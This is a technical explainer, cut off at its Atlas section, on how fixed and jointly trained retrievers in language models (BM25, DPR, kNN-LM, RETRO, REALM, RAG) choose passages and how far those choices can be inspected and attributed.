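# Learned and fixed retrieval in language models, and why jointly trained retrieval is harder to inspect

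## What is retrieval in a language model, and which parts of it can be trained?

A language model normally answers from its weights, the numbers set during training. The knowledge it can produce from those weights alone is called parametric knowledge. That knowledge stops where training stopped, and it doesn't include a company's files or yesterday's news. To supply missing information, retrieval adds a search component that looks through an outside store, picks a few items and passes them to the model with the question before it answers. This is commonly called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters lack.

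The retriever scores stored items against the current input and returns the best few. The reader is the language model that receives these items and produces the output. Most stores hold passages, which are short pieces of text, but some hold vectors. "Memory" refers to any stored item, whether passage or vector.

### One question, step by step

Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), from Facebook AI, is a convenient system to follow because later systems have largely kept its layout. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, use the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?"

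A retrieval system does most of its work before anyone asks it a question. Karpukhin and colleagues took a copy of English Wikipedia from December 2018, removed tables and lists, cut the rest into separate blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each block. This gave 21,015,324 passages. A neural network called the document encoder then turned each passage into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text and lets a computer measure how similar two texts are. The stored embeddings, arranged for fast search, form the index, which here holds about 16 billion numbers.

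When the question arrives, another network, the query encoder, turns it into 768 numbers as well. The score of a passage is the inner product of the two lists:

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} E_Q(q)_i \, E_P(p)_i$$

Here $E_Q$ is the query encoder and $E_P$ is the document encoder. The computer multiplies their two output lists position by position and adds the products. A higher sum means a better match.

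The inner product is a crude way to compare two texts, and Karpukhin and colleagues chose it knowing this. A network that read the question and passage together could judge the match more finely, but it would have to run 21 million times for each question. With an inner product, the document encoder can encode the passages in advance. Many pipelines recover some of the lost precision with a reranker, a slower model that re-sorts the retriever's shortlist. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the retriever, reranker and reader as successive stages of one pipeline.

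The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. Search software can find them, at least approximately, without computing all 21 million scores. Karpukhin and colleagues used values of k from 20 to 100. The reader gets nothing from the passage ranked just below the top k, even if its score was only slightly lower.

One passage that would answer the example question is about Sala Baker, the actor who played "the villain Sauron" in the films. It does not contain the words "bad guy", so a search engine that matches words would have difficulty finding it. Embeddings can place "bad guy" close to "villain". (Karpukhin and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the idea. It is not a measured result.)

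The reader then produces the answer. DPR's reader copies a span of words from one of the passages, ideally "Sauron", while other readers generate new text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave RAG its name, pairs DPR's retriever with BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters. BART processes the question together with one passage at a time, and the system averages the predictions, giving more weight to passages that the retriever scored higher. Today, the usual method is simpler, and software pastes all the passages into the prompt next to the question.

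Retrieved material can also enter a model at other points, and *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) sorts systems by where it enters. RETRO (2022) feeds stored chunks, already encoded, into the reader's middle layers. kNN-LM (2020) adds retrieved material at the end. For each new word, it looks up similar contexts in its store, checks which word followed them, and combines this with the model's own prediction. The number of lookups varies too, from one per question to one per word. In the agentic systems that Tang and colleagues review, the reader writes its own search queries and can search again after reading the results.

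### What training can change

Training could alter four parts of a retrieval system: the reader, the query encoder, the document encoder and the stored items. Designers have tried training most combinations of these parts. The index is made by running the document encoder on the stored items, so changing either one requires recomputing embeddings.

| What training changes | What stays as it was | Example |
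|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reader, both encoders, stored items | In-Context RALM (2023): an existing retriever in front of an existing reader |
| The reader only | Both encoders, stored items | RETRO (2022): a reader that learns to use what a frozen encoder finds |
| The query encoder only, on the retriever's side (the reader usually trains with it) | Document encoder, stored items, index | RAG (2020), from Lewis and colleagues |
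| Retriever and reader in turn | Whichever of the two is waiting | Two-phase fine-tuning (2025), from Lawton and colleagues |
| Both at once | Stored text only | REALM (2020), during pre-training |
| The stored items themselves | The reader's base weights | P-RAG, as Tang and colleagues describe it |

The row for training in turn comes from Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They first trained the reader with the retriever frozen, then froze the reader and trained the retriever on how much its passages helped. They also tested several similar methods on the same data. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage, training the two parts separately took 27.4 hours on their machine, joint training took about 49 and training in turn took 61. Answer accuracy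 was about equal. Of the three methods, however, only separate training requires someone to first label the right passage for each question.

"Learned" and "fixed" are therefore the ends of a scale. A fixed retriever's parameters do not change while the reader is trained or used. The retriever may be a neural network that was trained earlier on millions of examples, but it is never updated based on the reader's performance. For example, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained a family of language models from 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave all of them the same frozen retriever, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which returned five passages per question. Because the retriever was the same throughout, it could not account for any difference between the models.

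Joint training, at the other end, also updates the retriever according to the reader's success or failure. In the literature, the label also covers systems in which part of the retriever stays fixed. Asai and colleagues list REALM, RAG and Atlas (a 2022 system) together as jointly trained, and Lewis and colleagues say they train RAG's retriever and reader jointly. But Lewis and colleagues kept RAG's document encoder and index fixed, because updating the encoder would have forced them to rebuild the index repeatedly, and they found that they could get strong results without doing so. They trained only the query encoder and the reader. In this query-side training, every passage keeps its embedding, but a question's embedding may change, so the same question may retrieve different passages.

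*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained both encoders together with the reader during pre-training, rewarding retrievals that improved the reader's predictions. For later fine-tuning on questions, it built the index once and froze the document encoder, but continued training the query encoder and the reader. Describing a system as "joint" or "end-to-end" therefore doesn't fully specify which weights were trained in each phase.

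*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the computationally demanding periodic refresh of the index, which Lewis and colleagues avoided, among the difficulties of joint training. It also lists a sparse training signal, since only the top-k passages contribute to it, and instability when the retriever does not start from a pre-trained one.

Training the stored items does not fit the scale well, because a designer can do it with or without a learned retriever. P-RAG turns each document into a small set of changes to the reader's weights. When the retriever selects a document, the system merges those changes into the reader instead of giving it the document as text. AutoGraph-R1, which Tang and colleagues also cover, trains the component that builds a graph of facts from the documents and keeps the retrieval server and the reader frozen.

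In agentic search, the reader writes the queries, so training it changes which passages are retrieved even if the retriever stays the same. Search-R1, for example, uses reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to teach a reader when to search and what to search for. Its corpus is a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and Tang and colleagues found no agentic system in which the agent could alter the store it searches.

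### From memory networks to assembled pipelines

Models with a trainable external store go back to the memory networks of 2014 and 2015, which Lewis and colleagues name among RAG's forerunners. Researchers trained those models from scratch for particular tasks, including how they accessed memory. DrQA (2017) instead put an ordinary word-matching search engine in front of a neural reader. Work in 2020 brought these approaches together. REALM trained its retriever during the reader's pre-training, DPR showed that a modest number of question–passage pairs was enough to train a good retriever separately, and RAG took DPR's retriever and tuned its query side together with a text generator. RETRO and Atlas followed in 2022 with larger stores and larger readers. Then general-purpose models such as GPT-3 became good enough that, as Asai and colleagues recount, many developers stopped designing special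 architectures and added a search step to an existing model, with no further training. That is still the normal arrangement. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) describes separate training of retrieval and generation as the current paradigm and argues that it holds performance back, while Tang and colleagues define RAG as using a frozen language model. Neither review counts deployed systems, so the claim that most of them join separately built parts rests on the judgement of people who follow the field. Research on trained retrieval has continued, and much of the recent work is on search policies like that of Search-R1.

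### What an inspector wants to know

Someone checking such a system, perhaps an auditor or a developer tracing a wrong answer, wants to know why the retriever chose an item, how the item affected the output, and whether both findings can be reproduced later.

DPR chooses a passage because its 768 products add up to more than those of the passages it leaves out, an exact answer that explains very little. In a word-matching system, each number belongs to a term, so an inspector can list the words that produced the match, but Zhao and colleagues note that the numbers in an embedding do not correspond to terms. It is also unclear whether a passage should be judged by its relevance, meaning a person's judgement that it bears on the question, or by its utility, meaning how much it raises the reader's chance of the right output. Asai and colleagues observed in 2024 that passages which look relevant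 often fail to help with reasoning tasks, so a retriever that does well by one standard can do badly by the other.

It is harder to establish how a retrieved item affected the output than whether it was in the input. Lewis and colleagues tested RAG on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, RAG still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly, using either knowledge stored in its weights or indirect clues. In another example, RAG wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. One passage strongly influenced the word "Sun", but the influence then spread evenly over all the passages as RAG completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. BART completed the same title without retrieval when given the opening words, which suggests that the rest of the title came from the model's weights.

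Attribution means assigning shares of an output to the items that influenced it. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the output. A citation alone does not make an explanation faithful, because a model can attach a source to something it would have written anyway. Tang and colleagues ask anyone who credits retrieval with a correct answer to show that the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence and that the evidence changed its answer.

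To reproduce a result, an inspector needs the same stored passages, index, k, search settings and reader, as well as both encoders. With a fixed retriever, one saved copy of each is enough unless someone edits the store. People do edit it, since easy updating is one of the main reasons to use retrieval; Lewis and colleagues presented the replaceable index as an advantage of RAG. Joint training can also leave the index out of date. During REALM's pre-training, Guu and colleagues rebuilt the index only every several hundred steps, so searches between rebuilds used a stale index, built with older retriever parameters. To recover what the retriever returned at a given step, an inspector would need both the parameters from that step and the older ones used to build the index.

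## How does a fixed retriever choose its passages, and how far can the choice be explained?

Fixed retrievers range from formulas a person can check by hand to neural networks with billions of parameters, and they differ a good deal in how fully their choices can be explained.

### BM25, where every word has a share

BM25 is the standard word-matching score. It dates from the 1990s, when researchers built it for a search system called Okapi at City University in London. The score of a passage is a sum with one term for each query word:

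$$\text{score}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{\text{tf}}{\text{tf}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{\text{avg}}\right)},\qquad \text{idf}(t)=\ln\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

Here tf is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the passage, |p| is the passage's length and avg is the average passage length in the store. N is the number of passages in the store, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. The idf factor makes rare words count for more. The fraction is zero if the word is absent and approaches 1 as the word recurs, so repeating one word can raise a passage's score only so far. A match in a long passage counts for less than a match in a short one. The constants $k_1$ and b control the strength of these two effects. The theory behind BM25 does not determine their values, so people set them by experiment. Pyserini, a research toolkit, uses $k_1$ = 0.9 and b = 0.4 by default.

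Suppose the query is "villain lord rings" and the store holds a million passages with an average length of 12 words. Passage A reads "Sala Baker played the villain Sauron in the Lord of the Rings". Passage B reads "The old lord sold two rings and another lord bought both rings". Both have 12 words, the average, so the length correction has no effect. A query word that occurs once in a passage adds 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.526 of its idf to the passage's score, and one that occurs twice adds 2/(2 + 0.9) = 0.690. The counts in the second column are invented.

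| Query word | Passages containing it | idf | Share in A | Share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| villain | 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.63 | 0 |
| lord | 20,000 | 3.89 | 2.05 | 2.68 |
| rings | 10,000 | 4.60 | 2.42 | 3.17 |
| **Total** | | | **8.10** | **5.85** |

The table shows that passage A scores highest and that "villain" supplies 45% of its score. Without that word in the query, A would score 4.47 and rank below B, which is about jewellery. An inspector can work this out with simple arithmetic and be certain of the answer, because the score is the sum of the words' shares.

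The explanation is complete, but it covers only word counting, and the passage "Sauron is the main bad guy" would score zero for this query. Zhao and colleagues give "average salary for dental hygienist in nebraska" as a real query that simple word matching handles badly. The idf values also depend on the whole store. If someone added 100,000 passages that all mention rings, the idf of "rings" would fall from 4.60 to 2.20, and both scores would drop even though neither passage had changed. So even with BM25, an inspector needs the store as it was when the search was run.

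### Frozen embeddings, where no word has a share

A frozen neural retriever replaces this sum over words with the inner product of two embeddings, which in DPR is a sum of 768 products. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but no product corresponds to a single word, because the encoder mixes all the words of a text into every position of its embedding.

The positions in an embedding have no fixed meaning as far as the score is concerned. Take a toy retriever with two numbers per embedding, a query at (3, 1) and a passage at (2, 4). The score is 6 + 4 = 10. If we rotate both embeddings by 45 degrees, every number changes, but the score is −2 + 12, which is still 10. Rotating all the queries and all the embeddings in an index in the same way would likewise change each position's contribution but leave every ranking the same. A statement such as "position 212 contributed most" therefore describes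 the axes that training happened to produce and gives little information about the text.

An inspector can test a frozen retriever by deleting "villain" from the query, encoding it again, and seeing how far the passage falls in the ranking. The inspector can also swap a name, shorten the passage, or move the answer from its end to its beginning. The encoder stays the same between tests, so each difference comes from the edit, and anyone with the same files can repeat the tests later. But the effects of deleting individual words do not add up to the score the way each word's share does in BM25, because removing "lord" also changes how the encoder represents "rings". Tools exist that translate embeddings back into words, but they interpret the score and are not part of its calculation. Freezing therefore makes a choice repeatable and testable but not readable, both in DPR and in the 8-billion-parameter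 embedding model that Singh and colleagues kept frozen in their 2026 experiments.

A frozen retriever's choices also depend on its earlier training, which the user of an off-the-shelf model rarely sees. These models learn from collections of questions for which people have marked relevant passages. In their 2022 survey, Zhao and colleagues note that most questions in MS MARCO, one of the two collections that researchers use most, have only one marked passage but probably have more relevant ones. Training may then treat a good but unmarked passage as a wrong answer. The survey also lists EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions about entities in Wikipedia, which its creators built as a hard test for retrievers trained on Natural Questions. A retriever's weaknesses may therefore not be where a person would look for them. Because a frozen retriever doesn't change, someone can at least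 identify these weaknesses once and rely on the findings afterwards.

### kNN-LM, where the memory's share is visible

kNN-LM uses the language model itself as the retriever. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) kept the weights of a trained 247-million-parameter model fixed. They ran the model once over its training text, 103 million words of Wikipedia, and saved a key and a value at every position. The key was the model's hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers that the network computes from the preceding words just before its final step. The value was the next word.

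To predict a new word, the system computes the hidden state for the current text, finds the 1,024 stored keys closest to it, and lets each neighbour vote for the word that followed it. Closer neighbours get more weight:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y)\propto\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}e^{-d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the squared distance to neighbour *i* and $y_i$ is the word stored with it. The system then mixes this prediction with the model's own:

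$$p(y)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

On the Wikipedia text, λ = 0.25 worked best. If the neighbours give a word a probability of 0.6 and the model alone gives it 0.1, the result is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225. Memory contributes 0.15 of this, or two thirds, and the model's weights contribute the other 0.075.

The prediction can also be split into the contributions of single neighbours. One test passage describes a rugby team that toured Britain in 1888–89 and breaks off at "Having made a significant impact on the", where the next word is "development". The model alone gave that word a probability of 0.124, and the neighbours gave it 0.998. Nearly all of the neighbours' figure came from one stored sentence, which says that Joseph Warbrick, the team's captain, "had a lasting impact on the development". Other stored sentences also contained "impact on the" but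 received almost no weight. With λ at 0.25, the final probability would be about 0.34, and the Warbrick sentence would account for nearly three quarters of it. For another test sentence, about how a mushroom changes with age, the four neighbours that Khandelwal and colleagues print have weights of 0.031, 0.029, 0.028 and 0.018, and each is followed by a different word. The list of influences is still exact, but it is long and no single entry matters much.

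Few retrieval systems show the memory's contribution this directly, but the memory's share of the sum is different from the effect of removing it. In the worked example, the memory's share is 0.15. Without the memory, the model's own prediction would get full weight and the probability would be 0.1, so the memory raised it by 0.125. The share also depends on λ, which is set to 0.25 for every word, so a quarter of the total probability always comes from the neighbours, even when they are useless. When Khandelwal and colleagues applied a model trained on Wikipedia to novels, with a store made from novels, the best λ was 0.65. At that setting, the same neighbours at the same distances would have contributed far more to the probability.

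*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that combining predictions from two of the model's internal representations, without retrieval, recovered 55% of the improvement that kNN-LM brings. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a second internal representation rather than from the stored sentences, though in the readout all of it appears to come from the sentences. Khandelwal and colleagues made the search approximate by grouping the keys into 4,096 clusters and searching only 32 of them for each word, so it may have missed some of the true nearest neighbours. The 2023 paper found that this approximate search gave better predictions than an exact one, possibly because the inexactness kept the system from relying too closely on its training text.

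The readout also doesn't explain why a neighbour was close. The distance compares two lists of 1,024 numbers, which are as opaque as DPR's. Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether matching short word sequences could do the same job, but mixing in a model built on such sequences lowered perplexity by only 0.2, against 1.9 for kNN-LM. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 16 equally likely words.) The hidden states evidently hold more than the last few words, but this test doesn't show what else they hold.

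### RETRO, and what its frozen retriever made possible to find out

RETRO works with larger pieces of text and a much larger store. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, cut all text into chunks of 64 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. BERT, an existing language model whose weights they froze, turned each stored chunk into an embedding. When RETRO finishes a chunk, it retrieves the stored chunks whose embeddings are closest to that chunk's, along with the text that followed each of them in its original document. The reader then uses this material, through extra layers, as it writes the next chunk. It writes the first chunk of a text without retrieved material, because there is no earlier chunk to search with.

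Borgeaud and colleagues trained the reader to use the passages this retriever returned. They froze BERT to avoid rebuilding the index, which covered about 1.75 trillion tokens at its largest. Lewis and colleagues had frozen RAG's document encoder for the same reason. Freezing BERT also let Borgeaud and colleagues look up the neighbours of every training chunk in advance and save them with the training text, because searching during training would have been too slow.

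*Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens*, the paper that introduced RETRO, presents retrieval as an aid to interpretation because a person can inspect or change the retrieved neighbours. In its printed samples, each generated word is coloured according to the length of the run of text it shares with a neighbour. Given the opening lines of *Hamlet*, RETRO continues with Shakespeare's actual text, and the colours show that the same lines are in the retrieved chunks. With retrieval off, the model invents a scene in which Francisco keeps repeating "Approach me not". The colours show where the words in a sample could have come from, but they don't explain why BERT picked those chunks, although the reason is obvious in the *Hamlet* example.

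Borgeaud and colleagues knew that some of their test text was also in the store, so they measured how much of RETRO's advantage came from copying. For each test chunk, they found the longest run of tokens it shared with any of its ten nearest neighbours, then left out the chunks with long runs and scored the model on the rest. RETRO still beat an ordinary model on chunks that shared fewer than eight tokens in a row with any neighbour. They concluded that RETRO does more than copy and can combine retrieved text with information stored in its weights.

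Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, doubted this and looked at single tokens instead of whole chunks. They rebuilt RETRO with roughly 425 million parameters, a store of 52 billion tokens, and Sentence-BERT instead of BERT as the frozen retriever. Retrieval lowered the prediction error by 11% overall, 42% on code and 3% on Wikipedia. They then sorted the test tokens by overlap, which is the length of the run of tokens ending at the test token that also appeared in a retrieved chunk. The gain came "almost exclusively" from overlapping tokens. For tokens at the end of a five-token run, the error was 6% of the error on tokens without any overlap. For tokens without overlap, retrieval helped about as often as it hurt, and the net effect was slightly negative.

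The two results are compatible because they use different units of measurement. A 64-token chunk can share ten separate five-token runs with its neighbours and still pass the test of fewer than eight shared tokens in a row. An improvement on such a chunk looks like generalisation at the chunk level but like copying at the token level. The token-level analysis is more convincing because it locates the gain. But "copying" is a somewhat harsh word, since the right output also overlaps with the retrieved passage when that passage contains the name that answers a question. A reader that takes words from its passages is also easier to inspect than one that blends them with its own knowledge.

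Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested whether the frozen retriever chose passages by the right criterion. For each chunk, they compared the benefit of retrieval with two measures of similarity between the retrieved text and the text RETRO had to predict. The benefit had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of shared tokens, but only 0.33 with closeness of embeddings. This suggested that a retriever that matches words might do better, so they replaced the neural retriever with BM25 and kept the same trained reader, with no further training.

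| Retrieval at test time, same reader | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 14.00 |
| Frozen neural retriever | 10.87 |
| Frozen neural retriever, top 1,000 re-sorted by BM25 | 10.46 |
| BM25 | 8.95 |

Perplexity was about 18% lower with BM25 than with the neural retriever, although the reader had not been trained on passages chosen by BM25. Re-sorting the neural retriever's top 1,000 candidates with BM25 gave only about a fifth of that improvement, because only 22% of the chunks in BM25's top four were among those candidates.

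The designers say the retriever finds text with a similar meaning. That may be a fair description of what the embeddings measure, but it doesn't explain well why the retrieved text helped. An inspector who asked only why a chunk ranked highly would have missed that the reader model benefited mostly from shared words, which the ranking captured by accident and incompletely.

The fixed retriever made these studies much easier to do. The neighbours depended only on the text and the frozen encoder, so Norlund and colleagues could switch retrieval off and attribute the difference to it token by token. Doostmohammadi and colleagues could replace one retriever with another and change nothing else. If the retriever and reader had been trained together, a change in perplexity after the swap would have reflected both the quality of the new passages and the loss of the retriever to which the reader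 had adapted. Some of that problem exists here too, because the reader was trained on the neural retriever's choices. That put BM25 at a disadvantage, but it still gave lower perplexity.

Neither study establishes how retrieval behaves in general. They come from largely the same group and share an implementation and a dataset. Their readers had well under a billion parameters, against 7.5 billion for the largest RETRO, and their store was about 2.5% of the size of the original. The smaller readers are less of a concern, because Borgeaud and colleagues had found that the gain from retrieval stays about the same as the reader grows. The choice of task matters more. Both studies measured how well a model predicts running text, where matching words helps. Neither tested question answering, where the passage with the answer is often worded differently from the question. For that task, Borgeaud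 and colleagues replaced BERT's neighbours with the top 20 passages from DPR, a retriever trained on questions. RETRO then answered 45.5% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for a model of similar size without retrieval.

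## How is a retriever trained together with the language model?

RETRO's frozen retriever ranked text by a criterion that only partly matched what helped the reader. Joint training instead uses the reader's predictions to decide which passages should score higher. The training data usually contain inputs and correct outputs, but no labels for which passage to retrieve. REALM's 2020 training objective works without such labels, and many later methods reuse or modify it.

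### The REALM objective, step by step

To pre-train REALM, Guu and colleagues hid some of the words in sentences from Wikipedia or news articles and trained the system to restore them. The sentence with the gap is x, the missing words are y and a stored passage is z. In one of their examples, x is "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", and a useful z is a passage that mentions the pyramidion on top.

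The probability that the system restores the missing words is a weighted average over passages:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(y\mid z,x)\,p(z\mid x)$$

The factor p(y|z,x) comes from the reader, which processes the sentence and one passage as a single text. The factor p(z|x) comes from the retriever, which uses a function called softmax to turn its scores into probabilities:

$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x,z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{f(x,z')}}$$

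Here f(x,z) is the inner product of the two embeddings, as in DPR. The probabilities add up to 1, and a passage that scores 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

REALM's store held about 13 million passages, so computing the full sum at every training step was infeasible. Guu and colleagues instead summed over 8 candidates, which is a good approximation if nearly all the other passages have probabilities close to zero. Ranking passages by probability gives the same order as ranking by inner product, so the usual search software can find the candidates. The system then recomputes their probabilities with the retriever's current parameters.

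Training adjusts the parameters to raise log p(y|x). The reader's part of this is ordinary, since it learns to predict the missing words from the sentence and a passage. The retriever's part depends on the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters for the fastest improvement. The retriever's parameters affect only p(z|x), so the gradient with respect to them is

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{p(y\mid x)}\sum_z p(y\mid z,x)\,\nabla p(z\mid x)$$

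Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising one passage's score takes probability away from the others. Differentiating the softmax makes this explicit:

$$\nabla p(z\mid x)=p(z\mid x)\Big[\nabla f(x,z)-\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid x)\,\nabla f(x,z')\Big]$$

Substituting this into the previous line and collecting the terms that belong to each passage gives

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_z r(z)\,\nabla f(x,z),\qquad r(z)=\left[\frac{p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right]p(z\mid x)$$

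The weight r(z) determines how strongly a training step pushes the score of passage z, and in which direction. It is positive when the reader predicts the right words better with z than it does on average over the retriever's choices. By Bayes' rule, r(z) equals p(z|y,x) − p(z|x), the passage's probability once the right answer is known minus its probability from the input alone.

Suppose there are only three passages, A, B and C. The retriever assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reader produces the right output with probability 0.1 given A, 0.6 given B and 0.2 given C.

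| Passage | Retriever's probability | Reader's chance of the right output | Product | Weight r(z) | Retriever's probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.315 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | +0.367 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.052 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |

The products add up to p(y|x) = 0.27. B's weight is (0.6/0.27 − 1) × 0.3 = 0.367. The last column shows the effect of a training step that added each weight to the passage's score. B would rank above A, and the probability of the right output would rise from 0.27 to about 0.34. Real training can't adjust each score separately, because it changes the encoders' parameters, which all the passages share.

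### What the objective rewards

No term in r(z) requires a passage to be about the question. A passage's score goes up if it helps the reader more than average, and that average depends on which other passages the retriever found. The reader is twice as likely to answer correctly with C as with A, but C's score still goes down because B is so much better. If B were missing from the store and the other two kept their relative probabilities, the average would be 0.129 and C would get a weight of +0.159, even though the question, the text of C and the reader would be the same.

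Training can also raise a passage's score by accident. Suppose the hidden words are "July 1969" in a sentence about someone's birth. A passage about the Moon landing might make that date more likely, so its score would rise even though it never mentions the person. One such accident does little harm, because the retriever computes its scores without seeing the answer, and over millions of examples it can only learn patterns predictable from the input and the passage. But it can learn any such pattern that helps the reader predict the hidden words, including ones a person would not call relevance.

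The two often coincide. Guu and colleagues show that if the reader gives the right answer a probability of 1 with one passage and 0 with every other, the gradient is the same as in supervised training with that passage marked as correct. One of their examples comes fairly close to this. The word "Fermat" is missing from a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT, without retrieval, gives the word a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. With a passage explaining that 257 is a Fermat prime, and that a polygon with 257 sides is therefore constructible, REALM gives it a probability that rounds to 1. Averaged over the 8 candidate passages, the probability is 0.129. By the formula, the weight for this passage would be 6.75 times its current probability, which would push its score up strongly. Someone looking for text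 about triangles might have passed over this passage, but it is obviously useful once one sees the missing word.

### Why training can fail, and what REALM added

If the retriever starts with poor embeddings, it returns passages unrelated to the input, and the reader learns to ignore them. Once it does, p(y|z,x) is the same for every passage, so all the weights r(z) are zero. The retriever then gets no gradient and keeps returning useless passages.

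Guu and colleagues avoided this with a warm start. They first trained the encoders on the Inverse Cloze Task, in which the retriever gets a sentence and must find the passage it came from. This needs no human labels, and it gives the retriever a rough sense of topic before joint training with the reader begins. The reader started from BERT. Later systems also begin with a retriever that already works. RAG took its retriever from DPR, which was trained on labelled questions, and Atlas used Contriever, which was trained without labels. The jointly trained retrievers in these systems are therefore adjusted versions of separately trained ones, and how they select passages depends partly on that earlier training.

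REALM also has to handle missing words that can be predicted without outside knowledge. In "The pound is the currency of the UK", for example, grammar alone is enough to fill in a missing "is" or "the", but a retrieved passage would still get credit if it happened to make the right word more likely. REALM therefore adds an empty passage, called the null document, to the candidates. When retrieval is unnecessary, the credit can consistently go to the null document instead of whatever text was retrieved.

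The null document also provides a measurement, which Guu and colleagues call retrieval utility:

$$\text{RU}=\log\frac{p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid\varnothing,x)}$$

Retrieval utility compares a passage with no passage, whereas r(z) compares it with the retriever's average choice. If the reader's chance without a passage were 0.05, passage A from the table would double that chance and so have positive utility, but its score would still fall. Retrieval utility rose steadily during pre-training, and Guu and colleagues found that it predicted later question-answering performance better than the overall training objective did. A negative value is harder to interpret, because the passage may be irrelevant or the reader may already be able to produce the answer from its weights.

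When the training sentences and the stored passages both come from Wikipedia, the model can fill the gap more easily by retrieving the passage the sentence came from and copying the missing words. That passage would receive a very large positive weight each time, and the retriever would learn to look for exact copies of the input. To prevent this, Guu and colleagues excluded the source passage from the candidates during pre-training.

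They also chose carefully which words to hide. BERT's usual training hides words at random, and most of those are recoverable from the sentence itself. REALM hid names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", which a separate tagging model and a simple pattern search had found. The choice of words had a large effect on the retriever:

| Words hidden during pre-training | Answer among the top 5 passages, before fine-tuning | Questions answered correctly, after fine-tuning |
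|---|---|---|
| Random words | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| Random runs of words | 26.1% | 35.3% |
| Names and dates | 38.5% | 38.2% |

These figures are for the development set of Natural Questions. Earlier work had found little benefit from hiding names and dates in ordinary BERT training. Guu and colleagues attribute the difference to this kind of training needing a consistent signal, because the passages are never labelled and the retriever learns only from how useful retrieval is.

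Each of these measures puts a human judgement into the training. The designers excluded source passages and hid names and dates, which steered the retriever towards what a person would recognise as looking up a fact. Copying would otherwise have satisfied the training objective.

### RAG trains the query side

RAG uses the same weighted average for fine-tuning, with questions and answers in place of sentences and gaps. Lewis and colleagues gave the system no information about which passage to retrieve, even for FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, where most other methods did train on labelled evidence. They tested two versions of the objective. RAG-Sequence assumes that one passage accounts for the whole output:

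$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

RAG-Token lets a different passage account for each token:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\prod_i\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

In RAG-Sequence, a passage gets one weight r(z) for the whole output. In RAG-Token, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so a passage gets a separate weight for every token and the retriever learns from their total. A passage that makes one name much more likely can get credit for that name even if it doesn't help with the rest of the output. The difference hardly affected accuracy on short answers. RAG-Sequence answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly and RAG-Token 44.1%.

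Only the query encoder and the reader receive updates, and this makes the retriever's side of the training unusually easy to picture. The score is the inner product of the query embedding q and a fixed passage embedding d(z), so the gradient with respect to the query embedding is

$$\nabla_q\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_z r(z)\,d(z)$$

In the three-passage example, this is −0.315 times A's embedding, plus 0.367 times B's, minus 0.052 times C's. A training step moves the question's embedding towards B's and away from A's, and leaves the passage embeddings unchanged. Other passages with embeddings similar to B's will tend to score higher too, whether or not they would have helped. If two passages have nearly the same embedding, training the query side can't do much to separate them.

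Training the document encoder as well would remove that limit, but would require rebuilding the index as the encoder changes. *Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (including DPR retriever) for Question-Answering* (2021) describes an extension of RAG that does this.

### Four training signals in Atlas

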